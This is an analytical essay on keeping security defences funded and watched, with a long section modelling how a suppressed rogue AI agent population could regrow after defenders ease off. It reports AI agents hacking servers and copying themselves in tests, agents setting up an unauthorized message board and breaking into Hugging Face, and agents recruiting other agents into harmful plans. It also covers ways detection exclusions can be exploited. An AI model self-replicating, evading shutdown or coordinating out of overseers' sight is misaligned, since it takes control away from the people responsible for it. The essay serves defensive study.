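The CVE list nearly lost its funding in April 2025. MITRE, the American nonprofit that runs it, said on 15 April that its federal contract would lapse the next day. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) extended the contract the same night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The contract was worth $57.8 million and already included an option to continue until 16 March 2026, as The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* (2025) reports. The $57.8 million also covered other work, so it is not the list's annual cost.

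The government had made other arrangements by the time that extension ran out. longform.social (2026) reports that the list's board heard in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March". According to unnamed sources cited in ThreatBeat's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026), CISA appears to have moved the programme from discretionary spending to a protected line in its budget. That should make another sudden lapse less likely, but the programme still depends on one government.

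The list stayed online, but confidence in it fell. Some board members set up a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to make the programme more independent, and CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* reports that other organizations were preparing to replace the programme. A second list could take over if the first failed, but if companies used several lists with different numbers for the same flaw, they would lose much of the benefit of a common one.

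### American support that did stop

Other American programmes lost people or money in 2025. JD Supra's *Here Are the Five Top Security Threats from 2025* recounts that the new administration dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of experts who investigated major security failures, and lists layoffs and budget cuts at CISA among the year's main security threats. That September the federal government ended its support for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which warns state and local governments about attacks. The centre stayed open by charging its members.

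The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired at the end of the same month. It protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about attacks with one another or with the government. Congress revived it in November.

The harm from these changes is harder to measure than the sums involved. The number of staff dismissed shows that effort fell, but not how much protection was lost. Small towns that can't afford the centre's fees may no longer get its warnings, and companies may have shared less information during the six weeks without legal protection. The best test would compare the number and speed of warnings before, during and after each change, then check whether organizations that stopped receiving them suffered more break-ins.

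### Resilience or luck?

Shadowserver and the CVE list both survived their funding scares, but two rescues are weak evidence that the next will succeed. Even if half of all such scares ended in closure, there would be a one in four chance of both surviving. Both were also unusually well known. Global Cyber Alliance, a security nonprofit, says that hundreds of nonprofits maintain critical parts of internet security, often with very few staff and very little money. A small one could close without making the news, so we cannot tell from the known scares, or from the known resurgences, how often things end badly.

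CISA avoided a gap by using an option already in the contract, though officials left it until the last night. Shadowserver lacked the cash reserves to cover its loss and had to appeal to outsiders during a pandemic. It still met its target, which suggests real support, but donors might respond less generously to a third or fourth appeal.

If these organizations survive because they are resilient, they should have several months of reserves, no dominant funder and a partner ready to take over their servers. If they are repeatedly rescued in the final days before funding runs out, by different donors each time, luck is the better explanation. Service records would also help test their resilience, because an organization can survive a funding crisis and still send fewer warnings or take longer to assign ID numbers to new security flaws.

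### Ways to pay for it

Common Good Cyber, an initiative that Shadowserver and other security nonprofits support, is looking for more reliable ways to fund this work. It held workshops in Washington and The Hague in 2024.

An endowment would spare a nonprofit repeated appeals. With a 4 per cent annual payout, Shadowserver would need an endowment of about $125 million to cover its $5 million in yearly costs. That is roughly 60 times what the foundation urgently needed in 2020, and donors who readily respond to an emergency may be less willing to give that much for routine work.

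If the more than 9,000 organizations that subscribe to Shadowserver's reports split the annual cost of $5 million equally, each would pay about $550. But if the foundation charged for its reports, some subscribers would probably leave, and the owners of infected machines on their networks would stop getting warnings. A small levy on domain registrations would avoid this problem, because organizations would not have to pay to receive the reports. Registries and governments would still have to agree on who collects the levy and which organizations receive it.

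Governments can also do the work themselves. BSI set up its own sinkhole for about 30,000 devices infected with the BadBox malware, according to heise online's *BSI paralyzes communication of 30,000 BadBox drones*. A national agency has a steadier budget than a charity, but it mainly protects its own residents, and many poorer countries lack the money or staff to do the same.

Since 2021, British funding has paid for Shadowserver's training and outreach in several regions, including Africa. Between the end of that year and the end of 2024, the share of African internet addresses covered by direct subscriptions to Shadowserver's reports rose from 7 to 44 per cent, while the global share rose from 36 to 49 per cent. The faster growth in Africa suggests that the outreach helped, but the figures only count addresses covered by warnings and don't show whether anyone cleaned the infected machines.

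## What would happen to a suppressed rogue AI population if defenders eased off

Conficker infections fell by more than a third a year in the typical country once the worm's makers had stopped looking for new ways into computers. A rogue AI could keep looking for them itself. Each copy could find a vulnerable machine, choose an attack and start another copy, so the population would not depend on human operators who might lose interest or go to prison. We can only infer how such a population would respond to a lapse in control, using tests, one serious incident and a simple mathematical model.

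### What AI agents have done so far

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023. METR (2024) described a "rogue replication" threat, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, an automatic summary of that analysis, reports that METR thought authorities probably could not shut down stealthy groups of such agents. METR still gave a test specifically for replication lower priority than tests of general autonomy.

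AI companies also gave replication less weight. Anthropic first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then as a checkpoint, and in 2026 dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays releases. These decisions are defensible if other tests cover the same skills, but the companies made them before anyone had shown a model hacking a computer and installing a working copy of itself there.

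In May 2026, Palisade Research reported tests in which it told AI models to break into a server and install a working AI model. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of the attempts it did not refuse, and GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent. Both installed a freely downloadable model because they had no access to their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B, which is freely downloadable, copied itself in 33 per cent of attempts. In a separate trial, it spread through three servers in different countries in 2 hours 41 minutes after a single instruction, using a different security flaw each time. But every server had an easily exploited flaw and no defences, and Palisade had told the models to replicate.

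Agents might also start something similar without being asked. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents could plausibly have set up a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents operating without people knowing, and plausibly had a motive to do so. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* traces the motive to training that rewards agents for solving a problem by any means, since more computing power would often help. Starting such a group inside a company is much easier than keeping it running after the company notices.

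In July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had set up an unauthorized message board to share discoveries and coordinate. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites an independent investigation that counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 agents in the attack. The incident shows that agents can recruit others that are already running, so a rogue population can grow without copying weights. However, these agents ran on computing power that OpenAI supplied and could withdraw.

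Wu and colleagues also tested how readily an agent continues a harmful plan it appears to have inherited. Across four model set-ups, agents carried out the prohibited action in 40 to 95 per cent of these tests, compared with 0 to 5 per cent during ordinary tasks. Because the researchers planted the plans, the results show that agents can be recruited, but not that recruitment would spread between agents unaided.

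None of these works documents a population of AI agents sustaining itself outside human control. In October 2026, Crawley and Tanaka wrote that nobody had yet observed such a population growing rapidly. This is better evidence against a large population than against a small one, which could escape notice if it kept quiet.

### The critical population size

Crawley and Tanaka's model follows a group of agents that makes one joint attempt per interval to gain more computing power. During each interval, the population changes by about:

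N × [κ × p(N) − μ]

A group of N active agents has a probability p(N) of succeeding in its attempt. Each success adds an average of κ new agents per existing agent. The loss rate μ is the share of agents lost in each interval for any reason. The population grows only if p(N) is greater than μ/κ. For example, if a fifth of the agents are lost each interval and each success adds one agent for every two active, attempts must succeed more than 40 per cent of the time.

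If agents worked separately, a group's size would not affect whether it grew, because large and small groups would gain and lose agents in the same proportions. Size matters when agents cooperate, because they can divide up the possible routes into a computer and share what they learn.

The model treats a break-in as a search through branching choices. Each extra step multiplies the number of paths to check, so the work grows exponentially with depth. Crawley and Tanaka assume that each extra step also solves a constant fraction of the cases that still fail, and that the useful work a group can do is proportional to its size. The chance of failure then falls as the group grows:

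1 − p(N) = [1 − p(1)] × N^(−β)

Here p(1) is the chance that a lone agent succeeds, and β measures how much cooperation helps. With β at 0.1, doubling the group reduces its chance of failure by about 7 per cent. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical population size:

N_crit = {[1 − p(1)] / [1 − μ/κ]}^(1/β)

A group below the critical size shrinks, and one above it grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. Crawley and Tanaka give an example in which 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time but need a 20 per cent success rate to grow. With β at 0.035, the critical size is about 463. A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would see the group shrink and could wrongly conclude that a larger one would too.

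This is a toy model, and Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that it predicts real populations precisely. Its results depend on several assumptions.

| Assumption | What could happen if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Agents cooperate on a joint attempt | With separate attempts, there is no critical size |
| Each success adds agents in proportion to the group's size | Growth slows as computing power or stolen credentials run short |
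| The group loses the same share of agents at any size | Large groups may be easier to detect and lose a greater share |
| Useful work grows in proportion to the number of agents | Poor coordination can raise the critical size or prevent growth altogether |
| The mix of models and tools stays the same | Better models raise the chance of success |

Coordination problems can also limit how large the population gets. In one version of the 463-agent example, extra agents eventually get in each other's way, and the population grows only when it has between about 761 and 2,610 agents.

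There is little evidence about the real value of β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's published results for groups of one, four and 16 agents, and got values of 0.025 to 0.069 on a test of exploiting software flaws and 0.113 to 0.328 on a test of difficult web searches. Neither test involved starting new agents, and many other curves would fit three points equally well. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, so its published security results cover only groups far smaller than those it already uses.

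### How a temporary lapse could become permanent

The following lapse is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from Crawley and Tanaka's paper. Let κ be 0.5, and let a lone agent have a 10 per cent chance of success, with β at 0.1. This gives:

p(N) = 1 − 0.9 × N^(−0.1)

When defenders work at full effort, the population loses 20 per cent of its agents per interval, and the critical size is about 58. A group of ten therefore shrinks. If the loss rate halves to 10 per cent, the critical size falls to about three, and the same group grows. It passes 58 after about 26 intervals, and then keeps growing even if defenders restore the 20 per cent loss rate.

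| Length of lapse, in intervals | Agents when full effort returns | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Falls to one agent in about 24 intervals |
| 13 | 20 | Falls to one agent in about 40 intervals |
| 20 | 34 | Falls to one agent in about 62 intervals |
| 25 | 54 | Falls to one agent in about 127 intervals |
| 30 | 91 | Keeps growing, and doubles in about 32 intervals |

Each extra interval of lapse here takes more control to undo than the last, whereas with the constant rates of growth and decline in the earlier formula for tolerable lapses, each extra week takes the same amount. Beyond a certain point, full effort is no longer enough to shrink the population. If defenders restored full effort just before that point, at a population of 54, the population would fall so slowly that they might think the programme had stopped working.

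Defenders can still reverse the growth after the population passes the critical size, but the loss rate they need rises as it grows. At 91 agents, they would have to raise the rate from 20 per cent to just over 21 per cent. At 1,000 agents they would need more than 27 per cent, and at 10,000 more than 32 per cent. Even keeping the rate at 20 per cent takes more work in a larger population, since it means removing two agents from a group of ten and 200 from a group of 1,000. If defenders caused all the losses and could never remove more than two agents per interval, a group of 14 would add agents faster than they could remove them. Screwworm control had a similar limit, because a factory that could supply enough sterile flies to hold the border could not supply enough after the breach.

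The illustration is very sensitive to β. If β were 0.05, which is within the range for the software-flaw test, the critical size would be about 3,300 at full effort and between ten and eleven at half effort. The group of ten would be just under the critical size during the lapse, so it would keep shrinking. The equation also tracks only the average outcome, but each real attempt either succeeds or fails. Seven successes in a row would take ten agents past 58 even at full effort, and a run of failures could wipe out a larger group.

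### Losses that need no defender

Some losses happen only if defenders act, such as when a security team detects an agent or a company revokes its access. Others happen whether or not defenders act, such as when an agent uses up its computing budget or a stolen credential expires. Crawley and Tanaka combine both kinds in μ, but a lapse removes only the losses that depend on defenders.

Suppose the total loss rate at full effort is again 20 per cent, and defenders then stop work completely. The outcome depends on how much of that loss continues without them.

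| Loss rate without any defenders | Critical size | Effect on a group of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 12 | Keeps shrinking, slowly |
| 10% | 3 | Grows |
| 5% | 1 | Grows |

In the first case, a small group would stay suppressed even if defenders lost all their funding. The best way to prepare for a lapse may therefore be to increase the losses that rogue AIs suffer without further effort from defenders. For example, a company could make credentials expire within hours or put a low spending limit on each one. Such rules resemble Microsoft's block on macros, which kept hampering Emotet without continued police work. Someone still has to keep the rules in place, and staff may ask for exceptions because short expiry times are inconvenient.

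Agents might also learn to avoid these losses. An agent that earned or stole money could renew its budget, and one that found a steady supply of credentials would not depend on any single credential. A loss rate measured in a short test could therefore overstate the losses in a population that had survived for years.

### How rogue AI differs from diseases and botnets

| | Measles | Botnet | Rogue AI |
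|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs to spread | People without immunity | Vulnerable computers | Enough computing power to run a model, or access to a model that someone else runs |
| Protection after removal | Usually lifelong immunity | A patch for the flaw | A patch for the flaw |
| Where it can survive | Countries where it still circulates | Infected machines, with operators at large | Running agents, idle copies and public model libraries |
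| Could it hold back deliberately? | No | Yes, if its operators choose | Possibly |

Rogue AI would have no equivalent of herd immunity from past infection. Removing an agent from a server leaves the server vulnerable unless somebody also fixes the flaw the agent used to get in. Patching protects against that flaw permanently, but Palisade's agents found a different one on each machine in the chain. Conficker was easier to block because a single Windows fix closed the flaw it had first exploited. Agents that return to safe behaviour after being recruited by other agents may not be immune either, and Wu and colleagues do not assume that they will resist recruitment the next time.

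An AI system that could plan might also limit its activity while defenders were alert. It would grow more slowly but lose fewer agents, and incident counts would stay low. Officials could then cut the budget, as New York cut tuberculosis control when cases were falling. Unlike tuberculosis bacteria, which stay dormant regardless of budgets, a capable AI might learn of the cuts from the news. No test described here has shown agents waiting in this way for years.

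Active agents need computing power the whole time they wait. An idle copy on a disk needs almost none, but it cannot run until another agent, a person or a timed program starts it.

A rogue AI's clearest weakness compared with a botnet is its need for computing power. Emotet could run on an office computer, but the models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests each needed one or two data-centre graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. Such machines are far scarcer, and their owners have good reason to notice unauthorised use. Copying a model between servers also creates a lot of traffic, since one with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. But an agent can sometimes avoid that transfer by downloading the model from Hugging Face, which would look much like ordinary use. Agents did this without being told to in some of Palisade's runs.

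### Starving the population or hunting it down

These weaknesses support the view that rogue agents would be easy to suppress. The agents would have to keep finding expensive machines, and every active agent would leave traces in network traffic or on somebody's bill. If agents ran on stolen access to a commercial model, the company providing it could cut them off. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, adds that defenders could have whole data centres while a rogue AI gathered computing power from scattered devices. If the critical size is real, defenders would not need to find every agent, because a small enough remnant would die out.

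There are also strong reasons to doubt that defenders could clear rogue agents completely. Trickbot's operators rebuilt their network while Microsoft and the US military were attacking it, and nearly a million machines still had Conficker six years after it appeared. Rogue agents would use some servers in countries whose authorities could not or would not help. Even if defenders removed every running agent, anybody could download a capable model and deliberately release a new population.

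Both arguments can be right, because the first is about keeping the number of agents low and the second is about reducing it to zero permanently. Whether a suppressed population would recover during a lapse depends on how many agents would still be lost without defenders and how often people release new ones. A single new agent might soon disappear, but a steady supply could push a small population past its critical size.

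In a paper published by the American research organization RAND, Vermeer examines what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, once suppression has failed and an AI threatens a catastrophe. In this scenario, the AI has spread worldwide or soon will. One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the resulting pulses damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses would take about 150 explosions. Buildings would shield many computers, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

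Another option is to shut down the internet. Its naming system turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine of the 12 organizations that run the system's root servers have their headquarters in the United States. Disabling those servers would probably make most name lookups fail after a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting physical connections would be even harder because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and a great deal of private cable. Vermeer stresses that a shutdown would contain the AI without removing it, so people would have to remove it by other means while their own communications were down. Like a lockdown, a shutdown would hold back spread only while it lasted, and it would greatly disrupt everyone else's lives.

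Vermeer considers AI tools that hunt or crowd out the rogue system relatively promising but highly speculative. He mainly concludes that existing options may not work, so prevention is essential, and that governments should plan together before a crisis. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre. The paper is good evidence against letting a population grow large and counting on an emergency response, but it provides little evidence on whether routine work could contain a few dozen agents.

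Another RAND study, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), used four two-hour exercises, beginning in spring 2025, to test how officials might respond to an attack by rogue agents. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials, played senior advisers to the US president. They first heard about a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second round, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading worldwide.

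Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. That conclusion largely follows from the scenario's design, in which the agents already controlled some factories and other systems. The participants' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed, which is a more useful finding. They wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if China had launched the attack, but wanted China's help if rogue agents had done it. They also lacked a detailed plan, a quick way to analyse AI systems and a reliable way to shut down selected equipment.

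The same difficulty in identifying an attacker could undermine suppression long before a crisis. A few rogue agents stealing credentials would look much like ordinary criminals. Security teams might remove them without realizing what they were, and nobody would know how large the population was or whether it was growing. If the teams that could tell the difference were then cut, the population could grow unnoticed, much as malaria infections can when testing is cut.

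### Better models at the same level of effort

Measles will probably have much the same R0 in ten years, but AI models are improving quickly. In Palisade's tests, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, installed a working copy in 6 per cent of the attempts it did not refuse, and the version released nine months later did so in 81 per cent. Freely downloadable models improved too. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B failed in all 25 of its attempts, while its successor of the same size succeeded in four of 31.

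In the worked illustration, raising a lone agent's chance of success from 10 to 20 per cent cuts the critical size at full effort from 58 to about 18. A group of 30 that had been shrinking would start to grow without any lapse in control, so defenders would have no earlier budget to restore. Crawley and Tanaka recommend that AI companies estimate the critical size again for each generation of models and increase the number of agents they run only gradually. Companies could enforce such limits on their own agents but not on an escaped population, which could download better models as soon as they became available, though defenders could use those models too.

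## Whether automated defences would outlast human attention

If defenders kept rogue AI agents rare for decades, the people watching for them would spend nearly all of that time finding nothing. People do this kind of work badly. MITRE's *The Watching*, a research review, traces the problem to the Second World War, when radar operators missed more signals the longer they stayed on watch. Software could take over much of the watching, and AI systems can now find and repair some of the flaws an intruder would use. But somebody must still pay for the software, update it and have the legal right to use it.

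### How well people watch for rare events

People become worse at detecting things as they keep watch, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, date the first major laboratory studies to 1948. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe it as one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although its cause is still disputed. The decline typically begins within 20 to 35 minutes, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*.

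In *Cyber Vigilance* (2016), Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues tested 24 volunteers on a simulated security task. For 40 minutes the volunteers watched lists of internet addresses and pressed a key when a new entry matched one already on the screen. On average they caught about 80 per cent of the matches in the first half-hour and 69 per cent in the last ten minutes. The group with rare matches and a fast display did worst, falling from 60 to 44 per cent. Each version of the task had only six volunteers, and the group with frequent matches and a fast display did not decline.

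Some of the decline in detection may reflect caution. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites research suggesting that people often become more reluctant to report a signal, rather than less able to see it. Short shifts and breaks may help. An experiment lasting under an hour cannot show whether a team will stay careful for ten years.

The rarity of the threat is harder to fix, because rest does not make attacks more common. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave participants 300 emails, of which 1, 5 or 20 per cent were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1 per cent of the emails. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", since automatic filters that stop most attacks make people worse at catching the rest. Training may not help much. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from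 Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the usual kinds of security training did little to stop people falling for fraudulent emails in an eight-month randomized trial with 19,500 hospital employees.

### False alarms and the exceptions they leave behind

Successful suppression also makes each alarm less likely to be real. Suppose software checks a million events a day, catches 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of harmless events. With ten attacks a day, about one alarm in 100 is real. If defenders cut attacks to one a day, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real, even though the software is as accurate as before. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) names this base-rate problem as a primary cause of alert fatigue, in which analysts leave alerts unchecked or judge them badly because there are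 too many.

The best measurements of this come from *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023). It asked 51 people, mostly recruited through university computing courses and mailing lists, to decide which of 50 simulated alarms to pass to a senior analyst. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86 per cent were false for the other.

| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
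|---|---|---|
| Real alarms passed on | 83% | 86% |
| Share of passed-on alarms that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Time taken | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The drop in the second row comes mostly from the second group's higher share of false alarms, rather than from worse judgement. If someone passes on four-fifths of real alarms and one-fifth of false ones, 80 per cent of the alarms they pass on will be real in the first group and 39 per cent in the second. Both groups judged about three-quarters of all alarms correctly. The false alarms therefore wasted time but did not measurably reduce detection, at least within an hour.

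Over years, the more serious damage may come from how analysts silence false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 per cent, or roughly two to 13 a day, were real attacks. When a detection rule keeps flagging a harmless program, an analyst usually adds an exclusion telling the rule to ignore it. The paper traces exclusions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7 per cent were still in force three years later.

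Many exclusions were easy to exploit. An attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64 per cent of those that depended on a file's name or location by choosing the right filename. Maintainers were no more likely to withdraw an exclusion when the rule was the collection's only protection against a technique. Each exclusion may have been sensible when added, and some surely still are, but nobody had the job of reviewing them, so protection could shrink while the staff and budget stayed the same. The study covers a public collection, and companies may adjust their own copies.

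### What software can take over

A program can check every log entry at any hour without getting bored. How much money it saves depends on the task. In a Microsoft test, an AI tool took an average of 22 minutes and $3.60 to check each suspected flaw in Linux, according to the Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*. An expert might need hours for the same work. The saving is smaller for simple alerts. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) uses a rate of 12 alerts an hour, so at an assumed $60 an hour for an analyst, each check costs $5. The article also calculates that checking every alert from packet-level monitoring would take more than 37,000 analysts per shift. No company would hire that many, so the main benefit of automation may be that it makes checks nobody would otherwise make.

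In the 1990s IBM researchers worried that viruses would soon spread across the internet faster than human analysts could respond, so they built an automated defence called a "digital immune system". Software on a customer's computer sent a suspicious file to a central laboratory. Machines there let the virus infect decoy programs, extracted a pattern that identified it, tested a cure and sent it to customers. IBM later partnered with the antivirus company Symantec, which sold a version of the system. Antivirus companies still collect samples and send out protection automatically, but they also employ people to study threats that the automated systems cannot analyse.

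Automatic software updates have lasted too. Microsoft introduced them to Windows in 2000, and they now protect people who have never heard of the flaws being fixed. They are normally on by default, and software makers pay for them as part of running a product, so they do not depend on public concern about any particular threat. They still leave gaps, as Conficker showed, and many companies delay updates to test them first. The Times Leader editorial cites a study in which companies fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws that attackers were known to be using.

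### AI systems that find and repair flaws

The most open test of AI repair was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In August 2025, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help on software containing 63 planted flaws. They found 54 of the flaws and repaired 43, according to *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, published by ARPA-H, a health research agency that helped run the contest. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote 11 repairs for them. The 43 repairs amount to 68 per cent of the planted flaws and 80 per cent of those found, although DARPA says the teams patched 68 per cent of the flaws they identified.

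The average successful task cost about $152, and a patch took 45 minutes on average, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. That cost covers computing and AI models but not the engineers' two years of work building the systems.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, attribute most of the gap in scores between the seven systems to differences in stability. Three of the systems had severe problems, and one largely stopped working after its central machine ran out of memory. The winning system failed on every task from one Java project while still signalling that it was running. Only 32 per cent of one team's patches were correct, and only 23 per cent of another's.

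AI companies have since reported much larger efforts. The figure for Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which lends a powerful model to selected defenders, comes from the Times Leader editorial. The others come from The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026), Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) and Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026).

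| Effort in 2026 | Reported result | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | More than 129,000 verified flaws from April to July | Decided what to fix and when |
| Linux search (OpenAI) | 1,724 flaws reproduced within 30 hours, for $1.21 million | Reviewed attack code and patches |
| Patch the Planet (OpenAI and Trail of Bits) | 1,995 findings, 679 patches written, 466 accepted | Tested patches and decided whether to accept them |
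| Source-code search (Google's Mandiant) | More than 100 serious flaws in two days | Reproduced every confirmed flaw |

These are the companies' own figures, and they count different things. For instance, the headline about 948 patched Linux flaws is misleading because 948 is the number of working attacks OpenAI's system produced.

Repair is slower than discovery. Projects in Patch the Planet had accepted patches for fewer than a quarter of the findings by late October 2026. Trail of Bits, a security company, found that more than 130 merged changes had introduced 21 new faults, though none broke a security protection. Researchers disclosed 5,045 flaws in January and 10,740 in August.

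Automation can shift fatigue from the people who watch for threats to those who fix the software. KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026) reports that the head of the Linux Foundation said Linux's maintainers were overworked even before AI, although he expected the new tools to help them. The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports after AI-written ones overwhelmed its reviewers. Cisco and OpenAI are trying to use Shirudo to protect Linux machines until patches are available, by letting AI agents write and test temporary shields, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Cisco partner to fight AI bug avalanche*.

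### What an automated defence still needs

Replacing tired analysts with software solves only part of the problem, because other people can still let the defence lapse. The times in the table are rough judgements, since nobody has measured them.

| What it needs | Who could let it lapse | How soon anyone would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Legislators, donors or finance departments | Within days if it stops; perhaps years if it only checks less often |
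| Current AI models | AI companies, or governments that restrict access | At once if access ends; after missed attacks if the model falls behind |
| Legal authority | Legislators, prosecutors or courts | When an order expires, but perhaps only the staff who use it |
| People to handle mistakes | Employers, or volunteers who give up | Within weeks, as unreviewed findings pile up |
| Updates as threats change | The supplier or operator | Perhaps only when a new kind of attack succeeds |

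Automated defences need computing power, which someone has to keep paying for. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single run of one of the DARPA contest's systems can cost more than $1,000 an hour if nobody limits its spending. At that rate, running it continuously would cost about $8.8 million a year. OpenAI has promised defenders $1 billion in subsidized access to its tools, but only for six months. Partial budget cuts are probably the greatest danger, because a system that examines each program once a year instead of once a week still appears to work.

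All seven teams in the contest published the code for their systems, but more than six months later outsiders still could not use most of it because it depended on a cloud set-up that had closed after the final. Chin and colleagues had to adapt the winning system to run elsewhere before they could use it to find ten previously unknown bugs.

Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to about 50 organizations in April 2026, and OpenAI restricts GPT-5.5-Cyber to verified defenders, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026). The restrictions are reasonable, since the same models would help attackers, but they let a company decide which defenders can use its models. The French company Mistral is reportedly building its own security model because Europe lacks access to Mythos, according to IBM's *Security Intelligence*. Defenders without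 access can also fall back on freely available models, which are cheap. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* describes tests in which DeepSeek 3.2 handled basic tasks for less than $0.70 in total.

A company can let software search its own machines, but entering someone else's without permission is a crime in many countries, even to remove malware. In August 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that broke into Windows computers to delete another worm and install Microsoft's fix. It produced so much traffic that it clogged company and government networks. RAND has suggested using an AI to hunt rogue agents across the internet. Such an AI would need legal permission in every country where the agents ran. Officials would also have to renew that permission, and renewal can fail, as it did in Germany during the Avalanche operation.

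Automated defences still need people to review their findings and update them. If reviewers leave, the operator must either let findings pile up or let the system act unchecked. If the developers leave, the system may run for years against threats that no longer exist. Microsoft ended free support for most Windows 10 computers in October 2025, and the machines kept working without new protection. A neglected system might report fewer rogue agents because it no longer recognized them, and officials could mistake this for success. Regular tests with planted agents, like the planted flaws in DARPA's contest, would help show whether the system could still detect them.

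### How it can fail while the money lasts

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a job can leave people with its hardest parts. Engineers automate the routine work and ask a human operator to watch for faults and take over in an emergency. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and the operator gets little practice in the skills an emergency requires. Central American ranchers lost their skill at recognizing the screwworm in much the same way.

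People may also trust the system too much. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the evidence and found that operators check automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. This affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it. Operators also overlook problems that the system doesn't flag, and they follow its advice when it is wrong. Airports counter this by adding false images of weapons to some baggage scans, which keeps screeners in practice and measures how many they miss. A security team could do the same with invented attacks, though responding to them would take some time.

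Too little trust can be equally damaging. In the earlier example with one attack a day, a system that shut down every program it suspected would stop about 1,000 harmless ones for each real attack. Its owners would soon switch it off or add so many exceptions that it gave little protection. Software that acts by itself therefore needs a far lower false-alarm rate than software that only alerts an analyst, or it must take only actions that are easy to undo.

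Identical copies can also fail together. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it within 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. Releasing updates to a few machines first would catch most such errors, but it would delay protection against a fast-spreading threat. Using several different systems would reduce the risk of a shared failure but would cost more.

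The most serious failure would be a defender that became a threat itself. An AI that can enter machines, stop programs and copy itself to new servers has most of the abilities that make a rogue AI dangerous. It might pursue goals its developers did not intend, or an attacker might take control of it. Police removed Emotet through the botnet's own update channel, and an intruder could use a defence system's channel in the same way. In 2020, hackers used updates to SolarWinds network software to send malicious code to up to 18,000 customers. Tests by Wu and colleagues suggest that rogue agents might also win over defending agents by leaving messages for them. Developers can limit this risk by giving each defending agent narrow powers and having a separate system check its actions, but those limits also weaken the defence.

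### Funding that is harder to cut

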